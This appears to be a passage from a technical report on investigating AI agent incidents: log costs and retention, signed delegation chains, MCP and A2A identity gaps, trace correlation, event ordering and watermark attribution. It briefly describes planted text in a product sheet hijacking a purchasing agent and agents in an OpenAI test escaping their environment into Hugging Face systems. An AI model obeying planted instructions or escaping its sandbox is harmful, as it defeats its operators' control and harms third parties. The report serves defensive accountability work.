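Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its source cut the share of faulty runs in which the right step was identified from 98.3% to 48.3%. The test favours the design, because its designers chose six kinds of fault that its fields can capture. Real incidents will include faults that nobody planned for. Still, the result gives operators a good reason to add their own fields, and they can keep using OpenTelemetry because its spans can carry the extra data.

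### What recording costs

Recording takes very little time. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, most entries took between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second), while entries for compaction took 81.6. Entries averaged 524 bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event on synthetic workloads, and an extra 14 microseconds or so on 38 events from real coding tasks.

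Two other systems gave similar results. *AuditWeave* (2026) took 22.42 microseconds per event, which was 93 times its baseline but far less than a model call or a document search, which typically takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. *CascadeLedger* (2026), which audits systems that combine several language models, added 0.24 milliseconds and 1,168 bytes per request. The developers took these measurements themselves in controlled tests.

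The material behind the entries takes more storage than the entries themselves. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand entries produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day about half a terabyte, not counting any stored text. Screenshots for a single run of that length can take from hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, and an operator cannot fetch them again later because the screen will have changed. Some checks also require an additional model call, such as checking whether a summary still contains every constraint in different words. Nobody has measured how much overhead a busy live system would incur from capture at all five points proposed by Sardianos and colleagues, who list this as an open problem.

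### How long the records last

In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who responds to incidents for the security company LevelBlue, says that when employees use AI tools without approval, records of outbound connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what left the company. These records are frequently gone before her team arrives. Companies are also often wrong about what they log. On numerous occasions, a client has taken three days to discover that it could not find the logs she had asked for or had never stored them.

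Operators cannot rely on the model provider as a backup. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Both OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores no data by default unless the law requires it. These terms can change, so an operator needs to check its current contract. With zero retention, the operator's log may be the only copy of what the model received. This protects confidential data, but the other side in a dispute has no independent copy to compare with the log.

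*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. It would allow a longer initial period for riskier uses, such as letting agents buy things with a user's account. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act can run out before anyone notices an attack that built up gradually.

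If text from a conversation enters an agent's long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep the relevant part of the conversation for as long as the memory exists. This suits agents better than a fixed retention period because an old instruction can affect an order at any time while it remains in memory. But personal data in those conversations may also stay in storage for years.

Some incidents come to light only after the logs have expired. Services Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's access to its portal after twelve weeks. By then, a log with a 30-day limit would have lost the relevant entries. An investigator has to work with whatever survives elsewhere, such as the agent's memory, billing records and other parties' copies. Anyone who suspects an incident should therefore stop automatic deletion first.

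Hashes can help because they take little space to store. Sardianos and colleagues propose that operators publish commitments to their logs and keep these for years, even if they delete the contents much sooner. Suppose the buyer in the invented purchase notices the order only when an invoice arrives six weeks later. By then, the provider's copy of the model's input has expired, and the supplier has replaced the product sheet. If the buyer kept a hash of the old sheet and the marketplace kept a copy, the investigator can confirm that the copy is the version the agent read, but the hash cannot restore the text if nobody kept a copy.

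## Linking an action to an operator and an authorisation

In the hypothetical purchase, the buyer's log attributes the order to purchasing agent 3 and lists a $20,000 limit. The buyer wrote that entry itself, so the supplier has no particular reason to believe it. The marketplace can show only that somebody used the buyer's account. To connect the order to the buyer and to a permission, an investigator needs evidence that the other parties can check.

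### Why a valid login is weak evidence

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that one action can involve four parties: the user who requested the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A successful login shows that the credentials were valid, but not who wanted the action or whether they had the right to request it.

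The simplest problem arises when several agents share a service account, an account meant for software rather than a person. If all of the buyer's purchasing agents use one marketplace account, they appear under the same name in the marketplace's log. Only the buyer can work out which agent placed the order, and only if it kept its own records.

An agent can also use a person's credentials. After a login, online services usually issue a token, a string that software sends with each request in place of the password. An agent that sends its user's token looks like the user to the service. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal to help a doctor. The portal treats the agent as fully capable of a doctor's work and gives it access to every record, including a video it cannot process.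 The agent then bases its diagnosis on the text alone.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that when agents call other agents, a service further along sees the last caller but may not see the first, because an authenticated connection identifies only the two programs at its ends. In the invented purchase, the marketplace's agent might resubmit the order with the buyer's token. The order log would then show two submissions by the buyer, although the buyer's agent made only one.

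Separate accounts for every agent would solve these problems but would not show where an agent's instructions came from. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent's credentials remain valid after someone has used planted text to take control of it, so every identity check still succeeds. An investigator has to find the source of the instructions in the record of the model's input.

### How many organisations can trace agents' actions

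In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" across all environments. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025 and analysed the responses itself. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

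Strata describes the 28% as organisations that can trace actions to a "human sponsor". This is a stronger claim, because an action traced to a system may still have no known person behind it. If some respondents were thinking of systems, fewer than 28% could name a person. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because respondents assessed themselves and Strata sells identity software, so it benefits from alarming results. Tracing an action to another company's agent is presumably even harder.

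A second Cloud Security Alliance survey supports this. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agents' activity from people's. Shared identities are a likely reason. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 43% used a shared or generic service account for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity, while 36% gave the agent its own identity. The answers overlap because many organisations use several of these arrangements at once. This survey too was commissioned by a company with an interest in the subject, Aembit, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

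### A delegation chain that crosses a boundary

A better record starts with a grant that the principal signs digitally with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. The supplier could then verify the buyer's permission without trusting the buyer's log or the agent that presents the grant.

If the buyer in the invented purchase had used such grants and allowed the marketplace's agent to resubmit the order if it stalled, the chain would have had two links.

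| | First grant | Second grant |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Buyer's head of purchasing | Purchasing agent 3 |
| Recipient | Purchasing agent 3 | Marketplace's resubmitting agent |
| Permitted action | Buy server hardware on this marketplace | Resubmit this order once |
| Limit | $20,000 | $18,400 |
| Expiry | End of the week | One hour after the order |
| Link to the chain | None, because the chain starts here | Hash of the first grant |

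The head of purchasing first has to express the permission in a form that software can check. South and colleagues consider plain-language limits too ambiguous to enforce on their own, because a term such as "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They suggest having a model translate the user's wording into formal rules for the user to review.

When purchasing agent 3 needs help from the marketplace's agent, it signs a new, narrower grant instead of passing on its own. Each step may reduce the permission but never extend it, a rule security engineers call scope attenuation. Without this rule, the marketplace's agent could turn a permission to resend one order into a permission to buy something else.

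The marketplace checks each signature and expiry time, confirms that the second grant does not exceed the first, and stores both grants with the order. If it stored only the result of the check, an investigator would have to trust the marketplace. With the full chain, the investigator can repeat the check later without the buyer's help, as long as there is still proof that the public key belonged to the buyer. Otsuka and colleagues also call for research into schemes in which each agent signs for both the party that instructed it and the agent it instructs. In the invented chain, the marketplace's agent would also have to sign the second grant, and the marketplace could hardly deny having received it.

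Otsuka and colleagues find that services lack a shared vocabulary for permissions, so software cannot reliably tell whether one company's grant is narrower than another's. For example, if a buyer permits "server hardware" and the order includes a maintenance contract, the two companies may disagree about whether the grant covers it. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can also branch and merge. The receiving party then needs every branch that led to the action.

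According to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised which agent to take a particular action once a delegation chain reaches a third or fourth step. Authorisation is therefore hardest to prove in long chains, where an investigator has the most parties to rule out.

### How existing login systems could carry the chain

Most proposals build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. For instance, a calendar service can use it to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OAuth works well when a user gives an application access directly.

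An extension called token exchange means the agent doesn't have to borrow its user's token to act. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens. The server returns a new token that names the user in one field and the agent in another. The receiving service can log both names, which distinguishes the agent's actions from the user's own.

Tokens can also list several agents. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) contains a sample token that names a user, an agent acting for that user and a second agent nested inside the first agent's entry. The token also includes the permitted action, the system the action applies to, the task and an expiry time. An investigator could read most of a short chain of delegation from such a token. AGNTCY runs an identity service for agents, but it does not yet issue tokens of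 this kind.

The sample token is also tied to a cryptographic key. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it, so its presence in a request does not prove who sent the request. If the sender has to sign each request with a key, a thief needs the key as well as the token, which makes the log much better evidence of who sent each request.

South and colleagues propose three tokens based on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that verifies who a user is. The user first logs in to an identity provider and receives an ordinary identity token. The user then registers the agent, which gets a token with its identifier and possibly details such as its capabilities and limitations. Finally, the user signs a delegation token that states what the agent may do and refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes. The delegation token also has an expiry time or an address where a service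 can check whether the user has revoked it.

In token exchange, by contrast, the authorisation server issues the combined token, so an investigator relies on the server's assertion that the user authorised the agent. A delegation token has the user's signature, which would be harder for the buyer to disown in a dispute, unless someone had stolen the signing key.

The same proposal adds a step that could prevent misunderstandings when one agent delegates to another. In its example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes its limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a structured version, such as read-only access to two columns of a named dataset. The first agent or its user approves this version, and it goes into the log. If the organisations later disagree about what a permission meant, an investigator can see what both sides accepted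 before anyone acted.

Neither this framework nor its successors have become a common standard. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes another extension that would let services validate delegation chains. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a protocol that would also pass revocations to the other parties. A counterparty whose software supports only one of these systems could make little use of a grant from another.

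### What a signed $20,000 grant proves

A signed grant for buying something is sometimes called a purchase mandate. If the buyer in the invented purchase had signed one for up to $20,000, the supplier could prove that someone with the buyer's key had authorised the agent to spend that much, and the buyer could not credibly deny that its agent had authority to buy hardware. Only the buyer could sign a higher limit, so the supplier could not claim that its product sheet had waived the existing one.

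The mandate would not prove that the $20,000 limit still applied when the supplier accepted the order. When the buyer lowered the limit to $10,000 in its permission system, the agent's signed copy still showed $20,000, and its signature remained mathematically valid. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general problem that a token can outlast the conditions that justified it, and that the services accepting it typically have no direct channel to the issuer.

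Short-lived mandates limit the damage. If each mandate lasted an hour, the agent's authority could never be more than an hour out of date, but an agent that negotiates for several days would need dozens of renewals. Automatic renewals would have to use the current limit, or each new mandate would carry over the outdated one.

The marketplace could instead check the buyer's current limit just before the order takes effect. AGNTCY similarly checks its policy at each tool call, so a change can apply to the next call, not just to the next token. Identity providers can also use a standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol, to notify services as soon as they withdraw access. With either method, the marketplace should store the response or notification with the order, because the investigator will need to know what the marketplace could have known at the time.

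Even a fresh check may not settle the invented case. Suppose the buyer's server confirms the $20,000 limit, an employee lowers it a second later, and the supplier accepts the order a second after that. The confirmation was correct when the server sent it but out of date when the supplier accepted. The buyer's server could prevent this by reserving $18,400 when it confirms the limit, as a hotel does on a guest's credit card. Otherwise, the parties have to agree on which moment counts, and they may have to compare times from different clocks.

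A limit in a mandate also does not cap total spending. If the agent presents the same $20,000 mandate to two marketplaces and spends $18,400 at each, each order appears to be within the limit. Otsuka and colleagues warn that many copies of an agent can run at once with the same credential, which makes this kind of overspending easier. Only a party that sees all the orders, usually the buyer, can add them up.

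The buyer could avoid some of these problems by signing the final order instead of a general limit. That signature would come after the negotiation and cover the exact items and price. But somebody would have to approve every order, and South and colleagues caution that people who see too many approval requests start granting them without proper review.

### What MCP and A2A record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues judged that both had structural gaps in how they handle identity. The latest specifications show some progress on permissions but little on delegation chains.

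The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026, and Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, still described it as the latest in early September. Authorisation remains optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), so an MCP server may have no verified caller to record. If a server supports authorisation over the web, the calling software must send a token with every request, and the server must reject tokens not meant for it.

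The July version also forbids servers from passing such tokens on. This prevents one form of borrowing, but a server that needs another service for the same task must use a separate credential there. An investigator can connect the two requests only if the server recorded that one led to the other. The specification's authorisation flow covers one client, one server and the owner of the data, and the server cannot determine from that flow alone which other agents were behind the client.

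In April, Otsuka and colleagues objected that an agent with access to an MCP server automatically has access to all of its tools. This criticism now seems too broad, because under the July version a server can refuse a particular operation and name the additional permission it requires, which may depend on the details of the request. For example, a marketplace could require extra permission for orders above $10,000. The criticism still applies to servers that do not use this option. The April analysis also dates MCP's support for OAuth to January 2026, but a changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) shows that servers already had a defined role in OAuth by June 2025.

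In A2A, an operator can publish an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card so that others can confirm it came from the web domain it claims. Otsuka and colleagues object that operators write these cards themselves and no third party confirms the contents. The objection holds even for signed cards, because a signature doesn't show whether the contents are true.

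AGNTCY reports that A2A version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task when it lacks a permission. Its request for permission can travel back through the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. Logs of these pauses would show an investigator that an agent asked for authority instead of assuming it. But the protocol's working draft explicitly leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY has a commercial or strategic reason to stress this gap, since its own service would fill part of it, but the draft's wording supports its account.

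A2A requests also have no field for the operation that the sender wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text of the message. In the invented purchase, the marketplace therefore could not automatically compare what the buyer's agent requested with what the buyer had authorised. AGNTCY suggests an optional field in which the sender declares the operation. The receiver would use this declaration only to restrict the sender further, since a dishonest sender could otherwise use it to claim authority it does not have.

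### Agents whose operator is unknown

Grants and tokens help only if an agent presents them. Researchers found far fewer human principals than agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Someone who traces a planted instruction to an account there may still not know who runs the agent behind it. Reid and colleagues list the lack of standards for agent identity among the gaps that hold back controls on multi-agent systems.

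One proposed remedy is to give each agent an identifier that others can look up. AGNTCY lets an organisation derive identifiers from the login system it already uses. It then publishes a signed description of the agent, which anyone can verify without a prior relationship with the operator. Verification shows who issued the description, but the other party must still decide whether to trust the issuer. AGNTCY also allows self-issued identifiers, which can show that the same key was used for two actions but not who holds it.

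Registries can also record who is responsible for an agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents and issue them short-lived credentials. Such an internal registry helps an organisation recognise its own agents, but an investigator trying to identify another operator's agent would need access to that operator's registry or to a shared one.

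Identifiers and registries would not reliably expose an agent that breaks into a service, because it bypasses the normal entry point, where the service would check for an identifier. In the OpenAI test that AGNTCY describes, agents exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and then reached Hugging Face's production systems.

Identifiers also create privacy risks for people who have done nothing wrong. South and colleagues acknowledge that under their framework, identity providers could track an agent across every service it logs in to. They suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each service. They also discuss credentials that disclose only what a service needs to know, such as the agent's permission to place orders, without revealing its user's name. An investigator could still identify the user if the provider kept a record linking the pseudonym to the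 person, though the provider might refuse to disclose that record without a legal order.

Otsuka and colleagues argue that credential checks reveal information even when the credentials' contents are hidden, because each check still shows that an agent sought access, when, and from which service. Over time, these records could reveal in detail what an organisation's agents do. The buyer in the invented purchase might not want a marketplace to learn how often it looks for server hardware and from whom. Investigators need to connect such events, but privacy requires keeping them separate, and the researchers find no current framework that does both.

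Strict requirements may also exclude trustworthy agents. Large companies can afford to manage credentials, but hobbyists and small organisations often cannot, so a service that rejects unregistered agents partly selects for resources instead of trustworthiness. Otsuka and colleagues expect people whose agents are blocked to move to unofficial channels. Those channels may have no logs at all, which would be worse for an investigator than a log with a pseudonym.

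Requiring strong checks only at high-risk decisions, as they suggest, seems the most workable compromise. A marketplace could let unidentified agents browse but require a verifiable grant before an order takes effect. This would protect the supplier in a payment dispute without recording the identity behind every search. This approach would not help much on Moltbook, where an agent can pass harmful instructions to others by posting a message.

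## Joining the logs of different operators

Even an investigator who knows who runs each agent still has to combine the separate logs into one account. In the invented purchase, an order appears in the logs of the buyer, the marketplace and the supplier. The investigator has to establish whether these entries concern the same order, whether its text changed on the way, and the sequence of events.

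### Matching entries with a shared identifier

The simplest way to match entries is a correlation identifier, a value sent with a request that each party records in its own log. *Backstitch* (2026), a paper on tracing requests through separately run services, compares the identifier to a parcel's tracking number, which lets someone reconstruct the route through many independent depots.

The usual format is *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The sender of a web request adds a line to it with a 16-byte trace ID for the whole chain of requests, an 8-byte ID for the sender's current operation, a version number and a flag. A receiver that makes further requests as a result keeps the trace ID but replaces the operation ID with its own. Log entries with the same trace ID therefore belong to the same chain, and the operation IDs show which request led to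 which.

In the invented purchase, the investigator could search all the logs for the order's trace ID. If the marketplace's agent resubmitted the order under the same trace ID, the second submission would have a different operation ID, so the investigator could tell it apart from the original even if both used the buyer's token.

*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), which deals with tracking the costs of multi-agent systems, identifies the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A as points where such identifiers must be preserved. A finalised MCP proposal puts the W3C values in a field for additional information and fixes their names, because logs would not match if some developers added a prefix to a name and others did not. Support in the protocol does not guarantee that a trace is recorded, however. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official Ruby software passes the values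 on unchanged and leaves the tracing itself to the operator.

For A2A, Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension in which an agent lists the tools and other agents it called. If one agent calls another that also supports the extension, the second agent's list can go inside the first agent's. This would let the buyer see what the other operator's agent called, but the buyer would still be relying on that operator's own report. A supplier may also not want its customers to know which tools its agent uses.

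### Where identifiers fail

Identifiers often get lost at a gateway, software that checks and forwards traffic. *Propagating gateway OTel trace context to gRPC plugins*, a post on the user forum of the gateway vendor Tyk, describes add-ons that could not see the gateway's trace ID, so each started a new trace unconnected to the original request. The poster had written a fix, but the traces in older logs are still broken for an investigator.

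Operators also break traces on purpose. W3C allows a service to start a new trace so that outsiders cannot link its requests to one another, although it asks vendors to do so as rarely as possible. Companies have the most reason to do this at their outer boundary, which is where investigators working across operators most need the link. An operator can protect its privacy and still help a later investigation by recording the old and new trace IDs together in its own log. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) includes plans to carry identifiers in responses as well as requests, and it requires the group to reduce the privacy risks.

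Some older systems can store only half of a trace ID, so a search for the full value may find nothing. W3C recommends that these systems keep the right-hand half, so an investigator should also search for the last 16 characters.

Many services record only a sample of their traffic to save money. The flag in the W3C format indicates whether the sender may have recorded a request, but the receiver can ignore it. If the buyer and the marketplace each independently kept a random 1% of requests, only one request in 10,000 would appear in both logs. Sampling is good enough for finding slow servers, but operators should record every order.

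A matching identifier does not prove that two log entries belong together, because a sender can set the identifier to any value. W3C warns that an attacker could forge trace IDs that match real ones and make the monitoring data unusable. An investigator relying on a match in a dispute would want the sender's signature to cover both the identifier and the message.

A single trace may also leave out events that an investigator needs. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives each event a trace ID to follow the request and a separate delegation ID to follow the authority behind it. Both are needed because one delegation can lead to several traces, and one trace can include work under several delegations. The invented negotiation lasted several days and probably produced a new trace for every exchange. The trace of the order would not include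 the earlier request in which the buyer's agent fetched the product sheet.

Without a shared identifier, the investigator can estimate which entries match by comparing times, model names and the amount of text processed. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system for recording what agent software does, treats such inferred matches as weaker evidence than an exact shared identifier. For an order at $18,400, the investigator could probably identify the right negotiation this way, but could easily confuse the original order with a resubmission a minute later.

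A missing match can also be informative. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a record format for coding agents, gives the example of an agent whose log has no counterpart at the company's gateway. The agent may have used a personal subscription and never passed through the gateway, in which case no record is missing. According to the paper, distinguishing this case from a failed match is an open problem, as is measuring the rates of false, missed and ambiguous matches.

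### Message records on both sides

An identifier can show that two log entries refer to the same message, but not that both parties had the same text. To check the text, the sender and the receiver can each store a hash of the message. If the hashes match, the text arrived unchanged, and neither party has to disclose it to prove this.

Hashes and identifiers work best together. If the marketplace's agent resubmits an order word for word, both copies have the same hash, so only an identifier or a sequence number distinguishes them. Hashes of short messages can also reveal their content, because someone who wants to know whether a message was just "accepted" can hash that word and compare. The parties can prevent this by adding a random value to the message before they hash it.

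A single extra space changes a hash completely, so a gateway that reformats messages, for example by putting the fields of an order in a different sequence, can cause false alarms when operators compare hashes. Operators can avoid these by agreeing on a standard way to write each message before hashing it. But if an agent translates or summarises a message, no standard form will make the hashes match. The component that rewrites the message should store both the text it received and the text it sent, along with their hashes.

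Suppose the buyer's copy of the product sheet includes the sentence about spending limits and the supplier's copy does not. The hashes of the two copies differ, but that does not show who changed the text. The investigator can narrow it down if the marketplace hashed the sheet on arrival and again on departure. If those two hashes differ, the text changed inside the marketplace. If both match the hash of the buyer's copy, the text changed before it reached the marketplace, or the supplier has since replaced its copy.

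The practice of keeping records on both sides of an exchange predates AI agents. In the 2000s, Paul Groth, Luc Moreau and colleagues designed a provenance architecture for scientific calculations whose parts run at different institutions. The sender and the receiver each document every message and use the same key for it, so that someone can later match the two accounts. Each party also documents how its outgoing messages depended on the incoming ones, and can add information about its internal state.

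The architecture works well for the messages in the invented purchase. If the buyer and the supplier documented the acceptance independently and their accounts agree, neither can easily deny it. The architecture works less well for the links inside an agent. A conventional program can record which inputs it used to calculate a result, because its developers wrote the calculation. An agent's harness can record what was in the model's input, but not which parts of it affected the output.

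Even if both operators log every message, their logs still differ in format. An investigator can translate field names, but the same word can also refer to different moments. "Accepted" in the supplier's log may mean that its agent sent an acceptance, while in the marketplace's log it may mean that the acceptance arrived. The joined record should keep these as two events linked by the message. Merging them would erase the delay, which could determine who pays in this case.

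### Which event came first

An employee lowered the limit to $10,000 at 15:12:04.8 by the buyer's clock, and the supplier's acceptance arrived at 15:12:06.0 by the marketplace's clock. The limit change seems to have come 1.2 seconds earlier, but the two clocks may differ by up to two seconds in either direction. The acceptance could have arrived anywhere from 0.8 seconds before the change to 3.2 seconds after it, so investigators cannot tell from the timestamps which came first.

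The order was within the limit when the buyer's agent sent it. The agent submitted it at 14:03 by the buyer's clock, more than an hour before the limit changed, so a two-second error makes no difference.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, explained how to order events without a common clock in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978). He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

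- If two events occur in the same process, such as a single server that handles one thing at a time, the earlier event happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

If the rules do not order two events, Lamport calls them concurrent. Neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages, and the logs may not show which came first.

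Suppose the buyer's permission system notifies the marketplace of every new limit. The marketplace numbers its log entries in the order it handles them, and it logged the limit notice as entry 4,117 and the acceptance as entry 4,119. The buyer changed the limit before its system sent the notice, and the marketplace handled the notice before the acceptance. The change therefore came before the acceptance, whatever the clocks showed, provided the marketplace has not falsified its log.

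The numbers must also come from a single counter. If several of the marketplace's servers handle messages and write to the log in batches, the numbers may reflect when the servers saved the entries rather than when the messages arrived.

If the notice had come after the acceptance, say as number 4,120, the investigator could not have concluded that the buyer lowered the limit too late, because the buyer might have lowered it in time and the notice might have been slow to arrive.

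The investigator also cannot tell from the numbers when the supplier's agent sent its acceptance. The agent may have sent it before the buyer changed the limit, with the message still in transit when the notice arrived. This matters only if the marketplace's terms treat an acceptance as effective when it is sent rather than when it arrives. In that case, the investigator needs the supplier's log and some message that connects that log to the limit change.

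Lamport also proposed a logical clock, which operators could add to their agents' messages. Each party keeps a counter, increases it with every event and includes its value in every message. A party that receives a higher value moves its own counter past it. An event that happened before another then always has the lower number. A lower number alone does not prove that an event came first, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

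Securities regulators directly limit how far clocks may differ. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States, required computer clocks that record events in listed shares to stay within 50 milliseconds of the national reference time. EU rules that took effect in 2018 allowed a difference of 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading, one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trades by telephone.

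With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, the buyer's and the marketplace's clocks could differ by at most a tenth of a second. The 1.2-second gap would then have shown that the limit changed first. A marketplace for agents could write a similar tolerance into its terms, since ordinary servers that synchronise their clocks over the internet can usually keep the error far below two seconds. It should also number its entries, because agents can act in less time than the remaining clock error.

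### One graph from several logs

After matching and ordering the entries, the investigator needs to put them in a common form. W3C published a general model for this, PROV, in 2013. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains its three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as the product sheet. An activity is something that happens, such as the negotiation. An agent is a person or piece of software responsible for an activity, so the word covers the buyer's employees as well as its AI agent.

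Named relations connect the three. An activity "used" an entity or "generated" one, and an agent "acted on behalf of" another. The merged graph of the invented purchase would contain these relations, among others:

| Relation in the merged graph | Records that support it |
|---|---|
| Purchasing agent 3 acted on behalf of the buyer | Signed grant, held by the buyer and the marketplace |
| The negotiation used the $20,000 limit | Buyer's log |
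| The negotiation used the product sheet | Buyer's record of the model's input, with a hash that matches the marketplace's copy |
| The negotiation generated the order | Buyer's and marketplace's logs, joined by the trace ID |
| The change in the permission system generated the $10,000 limit | Buyer's permission system |
| The limit notice derived from the $10,000 limit | Buyer's permission system and marketplace entry 4,117 |
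| The acceptance used the order | Supplier's log and marketplace entry 4,119 |

An investigator would read this graph backwards from the harm. The acceptance traces back to the order, the order to the negotiation, and the negotiation to the product sheet and the old limit. The new limit is connected only to the notice. Only the joined logs show that the buyer had lowered the limit and the marketplace had received the notice, with no record that anyone used the new limit when the order went through.

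The "acted on behalf of" relation can apply to a single activity. The marketplace's agent normally acts for the marketplace, but if it resubmitted the order under the grant from the buyer's agent, it acted for the buyer in that one step. Sardianos and colleagues would follow these relations from agents to principals to assess who is accountable.

Researchers have extended PROV many times. *PROV-AGENT* mentions extensions for model training, multi-agent systems and human decisions in scientific workflows. It finds that the multi-agent extensions predate today's AI agents and lack core concepts for them, and proposes its own. Sardianos and colleagues add types for model calls, memory and pieces of the model's input, and keep the provenance graph compatible with PROV so that different organisations can exchange it.

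*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for AI agents, examines how much of PROV still applies. Relations such as "used" and "generated" need no change. Others, such as one event triggering another, exist in PROV only in a weaker form than agents require. PROV has no direct way to express that one piece of text supports or contradicts another. In the invented purchase, an investigator would want the graph to show that the product sheet contradicts the buyer's instructions about the limit. A log can record that an agent opened a file, but somebody has to compare the two texts to establish a contradiction.

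The merged graph should therefore record how strong the evidence for each link is. ExecWeave stores the status of the evidence with each relation. In the invented graph, the two copies of the order are linked because their trace IDs match exactly. If the marketplace's gateway had dropped the ID and the investigator had matched the copies by price and time, the graph would need to mark the link as inferred. Otherwise, later readers might take it for a fact.

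### Too many possible causes

Lamport's relation identifies every event that could have influenced a later one. Within a single agent, that includes almost every earlier event, because any part of the model's shared context might affect its next output.

Investigators of computer break-ins call a similar problem dependency explosion. A program that runs for days may read and write thousands of files, and a log that records only reads and writes makes every output look dependent on every earlier input. Researchers reduced the problem by dividing a long run into units of work, such as handling one request. Sardianos and colleagues consider the problem worse for agents because every token (a word or part of a word) in a shared context is a potential cause of every later action.

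The order in the invented purchase was step 212 of the negotiation. If each step could have influenced every later one, there are 22,366 possible links between the steps, and counting links between individual words would give even more. A graph of all the links between steps would be accurate but useless, because it would connect the order to every earlier step.

Sardianos and colleagues propose dividing the context into units, each containing all the text that came from one source at one time. The recorder marks each unit's boundaries as the text enters. The log entry for the order listed the buyer's instructions, the product sheet, the agent's working notes and 14 messages. That makes 17 possible direct influences on the order, few enough for an investigator to examine each one.

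Sardianos and colleagues next rank these units, first by comparing the wording and meaning of each with the agent's action. With access to the model's internals, they would also measure how much weight it gave each unit. They use both methods only to decide which links justify the resources needed for a counterfactual replay.

The method is weakest on text that the agent wrote itself. The working notes count as one unit, but the agent may have based them on the product sheet, the buyer's instructions and several messages. If the sentence about limits reached the order through the notes, the direct link from the sheet to the order could look unimportant. The investigator must therefore also split the context of each earlier step in which the agent wrote the notes, which is possible only if the recorder labelled the sources at the time. Comparing words can also miss a link if the agent paraphrased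 the supplier's sentence.

### When only the final text survives

Sometimes there are no logs to join. Someone may have copied a report by several agents into an email, or the operators may have deleted or withheld their records. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote each passage.

The method is a form of watermarking. A language model chooses each token according to a set of probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that, together with the preceding text, determines which tokens become slightly more likely, so the pattern changes from word to word and a reader does not notice it.

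The auditor has a register of all the agents' keys. The auditor scores how well each token fits each agent's pattern, then averages the scores over windows of 64 tokens because a single token provides very little evidence. The auditor looks for boundaries between passages where the best-fitting agent's lead over the runner-up changes markedly, then assigns each passage to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

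Nian and colleagues tested groups of four, five and six agents that worked in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each combination. All the agents used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. The method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent.

| Method | Tokens assigned to the right agent |
|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues' method | 81.8–86.7% |
| Two existing watermarks, with one key per agent | 74.4–84.2% |
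| Best method without a watermark | 72.9–76.6% |
| Asking GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19.2–32.1% |

The advantage over existing watermarks is modest on this measure, about two to four percentage points with four agents, but much larger for recovering which agent's text followed which. The watermark did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematical problems, although each set had only 100 problems. Adding the keys of eight uninvolved agents to a register of four lowered attribution accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, so a register could cover more agents than took part in a given incident.

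Rewriting weakens the signal. In a separate test, in which the auditor already knew where each passage began and ended, translating the text into French and back reduced accuracy by 2.4%, and translating it into Chinese and back by 5.3%. Replacing a tenth of the passages with unwatermarked text reduced accuracy by 5.6%. Cutting off up to a quarter of the text made almost no difference.

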